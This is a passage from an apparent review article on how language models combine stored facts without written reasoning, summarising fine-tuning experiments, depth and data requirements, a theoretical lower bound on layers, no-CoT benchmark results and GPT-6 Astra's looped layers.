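Shi's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to say a new fact but not to use it in further lookups. Shi taught three small models counterfactual facts, for instance that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked 213 questions in which a new fact was an earlier link and the last link was something the model already knew. The models could repeat 97 to 100 per cent of the new facts. Their accuracy on the combined questions was as follows, compared with the same chains before the change:

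| Model | Original facts | New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | New facts, Shi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

Many of the wrong answers were the intermediate item, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state. In Qwen2.5, the vector at the end of the phrase describing the country usually remained closer to the old country than to the new one. When Shi replaced only this vector with the one for the new country, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from at most 28 per cent to about 54 per cent. The second lookup therefore still worked but received the wrong input.

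The method in the last column adds two terms to the training objective. One pulls the vector for "the country of citizenship of" the person towards the vector the model computes for the input "Japan", and the other keeps the vectors for other people where they were. The training data contain no combined questions. This result greatly weakens the case that the earlier failure reflects a limit of the architecture. It does not fully explain the results of Balesni and others, because the models had already learned Shi's intermediate items, whereas in the fully fictional experiment those items were new too.

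### How much data and depth longer chains need

The models that Yao and colleagues trained from scratch, described earlier in connection with doubling, show what happens when a network learns the facts and the combined questions together. They divided the invented names into five equal groups. Every relation leads from a name to one in the next group, and every question starts in the first group. Their training sets contained all the single facts and a random selection of questions, and they tested the models on other questions. The table gives the smallest training set, of those they tried, with which a 12-layer model passed 80 per cent accuracy:

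| Names and relations | Links | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 10 | 2 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 250 and 10 | 3 | 20,000 | 40% |
| 250 and 10 | 4 | 80,000 | 16% |
| 500 and 20 | 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 500 and 20 | 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 500 and 20 | 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

The number of training questions needed grows exponentially with the number of links, but more slowly than the number of possible questions. The models therefore learned to combine facts, since memorising answers would not have helped with questions outside the training set. Accuracy rose abruptly, from 6 per cent with a million four-link questions on the larger set of names to 100 per cent with two million. Pretrained models and models with up to 770 million parameters also needed far more data for longer chains.

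Training on shorter chains first required much less data. A model already trained on 32,000 two-link and 100,000 three-link questions needed only 100,000 four-link questions to reach perfect accuracy. The number still grew with chain length, since three-link chains took 40,000 questions under the same scheme.

Yao and colleagues studied how the trained model found its answers by replacing its vector at the last token, one layer at a time, with the vector from a question that had a different intermediate name. Changing the first name on the chain affected the answer mostly in the first layer, changing the second did so mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later names did so in later layers. This is stronger evidence than being able to read the names off the vectors, because the changes affected the answer.

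Shallower models trained on the smaller set of names needed about one layer more than the number of links:

| Links | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

These models were trained on an amount of data that was enough for 12 layers, so some of the shallow ones might have done better with more. The five groups also made the task easier in one respect, because each fact always belongs to the same link of the chain and the network can store it once, in the layer that uses it. A real fact can belong to different links in different questions. For example, "Nicolas was born in 1771" answers a question by itself and is also the second link in the question about Chopin's father.

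### A lower bound that concerns the question

Yao and colleagues also proved that the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k/(8Hdp)

for some set of relations, if there are at least k + 2 names and the attention weights do not depend on the name in the question. Chen and colleagues' theorem for several layers does not apply here, because each of their tables takes a second input from the end of the prompt.

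The question has the form "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer? Answer:". Alice holds the relations and Bob holds the name. Under a causal mask, Alice can compute everything before the name by herself. Processing the name and the three tokens after it requires information from her part. Since she knows all the attention weights, she can send the weighted sums for each head and layer, which takes 4LHdp bits. Bob can then work out the answer for any name, so Alice's message must identify the whole function that her chain of relations computes. If the relations can form many different functions, the message must be long.

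Two relations are enough for this. All the names but one are arranged in a circle, and x₀ is one of the names in it. The relation f moves every name in the circle one step forward. The relation g sends x₀ to the name outside the circle and leaves the other names in the circle where they are. Both relations keep the outside name fixed. With three names in the circle and two links, applying f and then g sends the name just before x₀ out of the circle, applying g and then f sends x₀ out, and applying f twice sends none out. In general, if g never occurs twice in a row, the set of names sent out determines where g occurs in the chain. There are at least 1.5ᵏ such chains, and encoding which one was used takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LHdp must be at least k/2.

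The bits in this proof describe the relations in the question, not the stored facts, which both Alice and Bob know. In the 12-layer model, which has 12 heads of dimension 64, Hdp is 12,288 with 16-bit numbers, so the bound excludes 12 layers only for questions with more than about 1.2 million links. (The theorem takes d to be the full width of 768, which makes Hdp 12 times larger, but the proof also works with the dimension of one head.) The model accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so the theorem does not explain why four links took five layers.

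The bound also depends on the assumption that attention does not vary with the name. Without it, Alice would have to send separate sums for every possible name, and the bound would be divided by the number of names. That number is larger than k, so the bound would always be less than one layer. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious way for attention that depends on the name to help. *AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption when it uses the theorem to motivate a test of multi-step questions about videos, but such questions are far too short for the theorem to apply.

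A conditional bound for long questions does not need this assumption. If there are only five names and every relation permutes them, a question with k links is the permutation problem described earlier. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, that problem is too hard for any fixed number of layers with ordinary position-wise networks. The stored tables are tiny, so the difficulty comes entirely from the length of the question. Yao and colleagues note that this bound doesn't establish how quickly the number of layers has to grow.

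### Newer models without written reasoning

Whether a language model appears to combine facts depends heavily on the questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduced the SOCRATES test, which leaves out questions whose answers a model could guess and questions whose starting item and answer may have appeared together in the training data. On this test, the best models of the time combined the facts 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate item was a country, but only 5 per cent when it was a year.

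Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built harder questions by using numbers as intermediate items. One example asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The two facts are unrelated, so a text is unlikely to mention them together, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 per cent of the single questions correctly, so missing knowledge can explain few of its errors. The models had to give the answer immediately, with or without filler, which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question:

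| Model | Two links | Two links, with filler | Three links | Three links, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7 per cent on questions with two links and 3.9 per cent on those with three. No model did clearly better than chance on questions with four. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not switch off its reasoning. He counted every response that came with reasoning as wrong, but still thought there was a bit less than a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

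Filler adds no information or layers, but it adds positions where the model can work on the question in parallel. The improvement suggests that depth alone did not determine the original scores. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

The clearest evidence that order matters comes from two related sets of questions in the same post. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 per cent of the time when it had to add two numbers stored in its weights, such as someone's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, which it can look up at the same time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent. The model has learned the list of elements well, but it could use the list only after finding the sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 89 to 36 per cent.

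Open models still had the same difficulty in October 2026. Detkov and colleagues used a version of their Wikidata test without facts in the prompt, and kept only chains for which the model could answer every link. They also removed chains in which Wikidata directly connects two items that are not neighbours, since a model could use that connection to skip a step. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-link questions from memory, compared with 100 per cent when the prompt contained the facts. They answered at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more links from memory.

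Some of the difference between answers with and without written reasoning may come from recalling single facts rather than combining them. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning also helps models recall single facts. Writing related facts helps the model retrieve the one it needs, and the additional tokens help somewhat whatever they contain. It is therefore important to check single facts under the same conditions as the combined questions.

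### GPT-6 Astra and repeated layers

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains from memory. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. Four of the prompts form a ladder. The shortest begins with Belgrade, whose airport bears the name of an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace Belgrade with increasingly indirect descriptions:

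| Belgrade appears as | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five links when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two to three. The questions were new, so Astra cannot simply have memorised the answers, but it may have skipped some steps. The study is also small and has no baseline for guessing. Performance is again much better when the facts are in the prompt. On the lookup task in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten links.

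Looped layers could explain some of this improvement. The Information reported that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited how much it does this, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026). *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. A large increase in sequential steps therefore does not explain the improvement.

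But looping changes which facts a model can use late in its computation, because the model can return to a stored fact after finding the intermediate item. Subramani suggests that this may be why Astra does so well. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies looped models for the same purpose. With a second pass, the small looped models described earlier could answer new two-link questions, though not reliably. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, so its better scores might also come from its training or size.
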